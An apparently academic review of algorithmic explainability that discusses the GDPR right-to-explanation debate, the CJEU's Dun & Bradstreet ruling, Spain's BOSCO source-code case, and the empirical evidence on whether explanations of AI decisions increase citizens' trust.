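Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reports, without taking a side, a dispute over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right to explanation". The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that this amounts to a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. They read the phrase as covering how a system works in general, and pointed out that the GDPR mentions explaining a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage.

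The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost just 10 euros a month, and the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or even to give adequate reasons why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU court what the company had to do.

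The CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but the company could meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

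This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles, since a general description of credit scoring would not tell the customer what the company did with her data. The ruling also bears on two points that Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo leaves open. The words "actually applied" set a fidelity condition, because a plausible account of a different procedure would not satisfy them. The account of changed data that the Court accepts is a kind of counterfactual explanation, which the company can give without revealing the system's components.

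The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when an agency's official really makes the decision and uses the algorithm only as advice. Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually cover some of these cases. Trade secrets can also restrict what the person sees. If a company invokes them, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure, so a judge may understand a decision better than the person it affects.

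### BOSCO and access to source code

A right to an individual explanation does not let the public check a system as a whole. This was the issue in the Spanish case over BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts sided with it. On September 11, 2025, the Spanish Supreme Court overruled them and recognized Civio's right to access the code (judgment 1119/2025).

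One court ordered access to code and the other held that an algorithm is not an adequate explanation, but the rulings are compatible because they serve people with different needs. A customer who wants to know why a company turned her down needs an answer she can understand. Civio wanted to find out whether the program applied the law correctly to everyone, and it needed the code for a full check. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that people wrote down in advance, so a programmer can compare the code with the regulation line by line. With a system that learned its criteria from data, the code alone would reveal much less.

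BOSCO illustrates Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's argument better than the self-driving car does. It involves a government, a legal entitlement and citizens who want to check how officials use their power, which is the relationship Schedler describes. However, the case only partly supports her view that transparency comes before explanation. In 2019, years before the judgment, Civio used technical documentation and test results to report that BOSCO was wrongly denying the discount to eligible people. It had not seen the source code. Civio therefore needed some information about the program to expose these errors, but not access to every component.

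Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica*, discuss public registers of algorithms as another way, besides publishing code, for public bodies to open their systems to scrutiny. Amsterdam and Helsinki pioneered these registers, but progress in Spain has been slow. Barcelona planned one in 2021 but had not launched it when they wrote, and a Catalan register of AI tools in health care contained 170 entries that the public could not consult individually. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico add that public administrations sometimes fail to publish information about their systems because they do not have it. A right to explanation or a right of access is then of little help, unless the agency's purchase contract required the supplier to provide the information.

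## Kinds of explanation and their effect on trust

A right to an explanation leaves open what kind of explanation a person should get. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo argues that no single kind suits every use of AI, and she classifies explanations by their audience, level and form. She also expects explanations to increase trust in AI, though she admits that little evidence supports this.

### Her classification

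Ortiz de Zárate begins by contrasting everyday and scientific explanations. Telling your partner why you didn't take out the trash is an everyday explanation. It depends heavily on who is listening, and it only has to work on that occasion. An account of how a star evolves is scientific, so it should hold in any context and use precise concepts.

Ortiz de Zárate considers explanations for AI experts scientific, and says those for citizens must be easy to follow but still rigorous. Which group a person belongs to depends on their role, so an AI expert who applies for a public benefit deals with the system as a citizen.

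Explanations for citizens also differ in precision, meaning how closely they match the system, and in completeness, since they can be local or cover the whole system. They can be descriptive, explaining how the system works, or justificatory, giving the criteria behind a decision.

According to Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, researchers have paid more attention to justificatory explanations because they assume that citizens find them more satisfying, but there is no consensus on this yet. She expects it to depend on how the AI is used. People probably want a different kind of explanation from software that helps with their tax return than from a system that helps their doctor make a diagnosis.

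Ortiz de Zárate defines precision as both the degree of detail and the match with reality, as if these were the same, but a detailed explanation can still be wrong. For example, a bank could give an applicant an exact but incorrect income threshold.

### The loan example

Her example of a justificatory explanation is counterfactual. A bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns 30,000 euros a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned 45,000 or more. The explanation is meant for a citizen. It is local because it covers one person's result and one variable, and justificatory because it gives income as a criterion. Judging its precision requires comparing it with the system.

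An invented scoring rule shows what such an explanation can leave out. Suppose the bank gives one point for every 1,000 euros of annual income and five points for every full year in the current job, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. The applicant earns 30,000 euros a year and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 30 + (5 × 3) = 45.

| Situation | Income (euros) | Years in job | Points | Result |
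|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | 30,000 | 3 | 45 | Refused |
| Higher income | 45,000 | 3 | 60 | Accepted |
| Longer in the job | 30,000 | 6 | 60 | Accepted |
| Some of both | 40,000 | 4 | 60 | Accepted |
| New job with higher pay | 45,000 | 0 | 45 | Refused |

The bank's explanation is true, but so are the alternatives in the third and fourth rows. The figure of 45,000 euros applies only to people with three years in their job and isn't an income threshold in the rule itself. If the applicant takes it as a general promise and moves to a new job that pays 45,000, she loses her years of service and ends up with 45 points again.

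Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, reports a similar objection from Karimi and colleagues, who found that the closest counterfactual may not give people a feasible way to change a decision because it ignores causal relations. In this case, changing jobs affects both income and years of service.

Someone also has to choose which counterfactual to give. The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the smallest change, but that requires deciding whether 15,000 euros is a bigger change than three years. Páez points out that there is no principled way to choose the measure of closeness. The bank or its software supplier therefore makes the choice, which affects what the applicant can contest.

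Suppose she has been in her job for six years, but the bank's records omit three in which she worked part-time while caring for a child. With the correct figure she would have scored 60. The bank could describe its rule accurately by mentioning either her income or her years of service. If it mentions only income, she will check her payslips, find that 30,000 is right and probably give up. If it mentions years of service, she will find the error, and perhaps grounds for a discrimination complaint.

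The bank doesn't have to intend this result, but some organizations might. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) reports researchers' warnings that companies could use explanations to steer people toward a third party's interests, or to encourage trust that a system doesn't deserve.

The bank could avoid the problem by publishing the rule, which is simple enough to explain precisely and completely in one sentence. The trade-off between precision and completeness arises only with more complicated systems.

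Páez gives a reason to doubt that a local explanation is enough for those systems. He argues that a person understands why a system made a decision only if she can answer a range of "what if" questions about it, which requires some understanding of how the whole system works. He prefers surrogate models, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that approximate the original. The case of the applicant who changed jobs supports his argument, because she could not have predicted her second refusal from the bank's explanation. But he acknowledges that surrogates simple enough to understand are less accurate than the original. The applicant would therefore still need a result from the real system to be sure about her own case.

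### Code as an explanation for experts

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo thinks experts can take a program's code as the explanation. This is true of the loan rule, since a programmer would find the points and the threshold in a few lines. It is also true of BOSCO, the Spanish electricity-discount program.

It fails for a trained neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in its code. Páez argues that even someone who could see every weight would not know how to interpret them in terms of the original inputs. Under the loan rule, an extra 1,000 euros of income always adds one point, but in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so an expert could not look up a fixed effect for income.

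Páez also makes the stronger but less convincing claim that nobody can verify which set of weights produced a given result, because many different sets can make equally accurate predictions. An organization that runs a network normally has its weights on file, so the difficulty is interpreting them.

Researchers have developed tools to help with this, but Páez considers them limited. One tool produces a heat map of a chest X-ray that shows in red the areas that counted most toward a diagnosis of pneumonia. He cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who object that a doctor still cannot tell what the network responded to within a red area. It might have been a sign of disease, or a texture caused by the way the image was taken. Other tools can give very different explanations of the same result after a trivial change to the input.

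Most of the technical studies he cites on this point date from 2017 to 2021, and he does not discuss generative AI, so his criticisms may not apply to newer methods. Martén Saborío, in *Explicando lo inexplicable*, also concludes that explainability tools do not guarantee a result that explains anything.

Engineers who have to repair a neural network need more than its code. They may also need the weights, the training data and the chance to run the system on cases they choose.

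### Ehsan and Riedl's robots

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo thinks it is reasonable to expect people to trust systems more when they can understand them. She thinks trust matters because citizens who distrust AI may reject it, which would make governing harder. However, she warns that trust often depends on mental shortcuts and prejudices, such as an existing opinion of the institution that uses the system. As evidence, she cites a 2021 paper by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl in which, by her account, people most trusted an explanation in mathematical and computational language, which should have been the hardest to understand.

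Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, the journal version of that paper, take the finding from an earlier experiment by Ehsan and colleagues. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped in a dome, who depended on a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, another announced its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed numbers.

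The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available move was, but the researchers did not label them. Even someone who recognized them could not have worked out why one move scored higher than another. The researchers included this robot only as a baseline.

Participants with a background in AI rated the numerical one the least understandable of the three, but also more intelligent. Some said mathematics had an "aura of intelligence", and many thought they could use the numbers later even though they could not understand them now. Participants without such a background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they were hard to understand.

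Ehsan and Riedl call this over-trust and treat it as an "explainability pitfall", a harmful effect of an explanation that nobody designed to deceive. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo suggests that perceived competence may have produced the trust, which fits what the participants said. But she uses the paper only to show that the relationship between explanation and trust is complex, and does not mention that Ehsan and Riedl consider the trust misplaced. That point matters more for her argument, because if unlabeled numbers can make people trust a robot, a public agency cannot treat high trust as a sign that citizens understand its system.

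### Evidence on trust

Experiments on government algorithms give her expectation some support. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared how making an algorithm accessible and explaining it affect trust, which roughly matches her distinction between transparency and explainability. He tested two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, and some of this trust extended to the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

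Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated Grimmelikhuijsen's research in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. They confirmed that explanations increase trust, but unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that access to the algorithm also mattered. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Ortiz de Zárate's claim that transparency is not enough fits the original results better than the replication, at least for trust.

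In a study of Dutch police services, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that included instructions for getting the result the person wanted, much as a counterfactual might. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier conference abstract of the research, described their effect as "limited but real".

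Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues concluded that explanations in any form increased trust and suggested that citizens may simply respond to the government's effort to explain. If so, a careless or misleading explanation might increase trust about as much as an accurate one.

The closest test of her expectation is *Can AI Help Explain AI*, by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026). They showed 128 people technical charts that explained AI predictions in seven scenarios, with and without a plain-language explanation written by a language model. On five-point scales, adding the text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both effects are modest, at 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the changes within individuals.

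Almost all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding, as Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would predict. But Truss and colleagues caution that this does not prove one caused the other, because they did not vary understanding separately. People with the least experience of explainability tools gained the most. The text increased trust by about the same amount whether the chart explained a single prediction or the whole model, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer local or complete explanations for increasing trust.

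Across the wider literature, the link between explainability and trust is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

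Páez is more skeptical. He calls the idea that transparency promotes trust "más una suposición a priori que una tesis basada en evidencia empírica" (more an a priori assumption than a thesis based on empirical evidence). He acknowledges positive findings, including a study of 350 users of automated news services, but considers the negative evidence much more extensive and convincing. Papenmeier and colleagues, for example, found that highly faithful explanations reduced people's trust in accurate classifiers.

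He also cites Kästner and colleagues' three reasons why an explanation may fail to increase trust. A person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand or use the explanation.

The meta-analysis suggests that Páez goes too far if he means trust as people report it, since the average effect is small but positive. This is compatible with the many studies he cites that found no effect or a negative one. His skepticism is more persuasive about whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems.

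### Well-placed trust

Atf and Lewis point out that trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. The difference matters because, as Kästner and colleagues note, an explanation can lower trust by revealing a fault. Such an explanation has succeeded, but researchers who measured only trust would count it as a failure.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a more demanding standard. People rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. They over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

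This standard suits an official who receives a system's recommendation, but it needs some adaptation for citizens, who usually receive a decision they cannot simply reject. Their trust is well placed if they accept correct decisions and contest wrong ones. The loan applicant with three missing years on her record ought to contest the refusal. An explanation about her income that reassures her increases her trust but leaves her worse off.

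Some of the studies Páez reviews found problems of this kind. Explanations helped build trust among medical staff, but also encouraged too much confidence in the model. Schmidt and colleagues found the opposite problem in a text classifier, where transparency reduced trust mainly when the classifier was right. Páez also cites evidence that people who report more trust and understanding after an explanation do not necessarily perform better at the task. Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding and trust, so their results do not show whether participants became better at recognizing a bad prediction.

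Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo suggests that explanations are especially useful for building trust when a public agency first introduces AI and citizens are most uncertain. But that is also when the agency has had the least time to find the system's errors, so citizens have good reason to be cautious. An agency that judged its explanations by how much trust they produced could discourage the complaints that would reveal those errors. It would learn more by checking whether people who received an explanation were better at spotting wrong decisions.

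Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that make people think instead of simply accepting the result, such as interactive counterfactuals that let them explore "what if" scenarios. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, tried these in a simulated loan application and found that interactivity increased users' engagement and confidence. Greater confidence does not necessarily mean better judgment, but interactivity would also let the loan applicant, rather than the bank, choose the counterfactual. By entering different incomes and years of service, she would see that years of service count and that the bank had recorded three instead of six.
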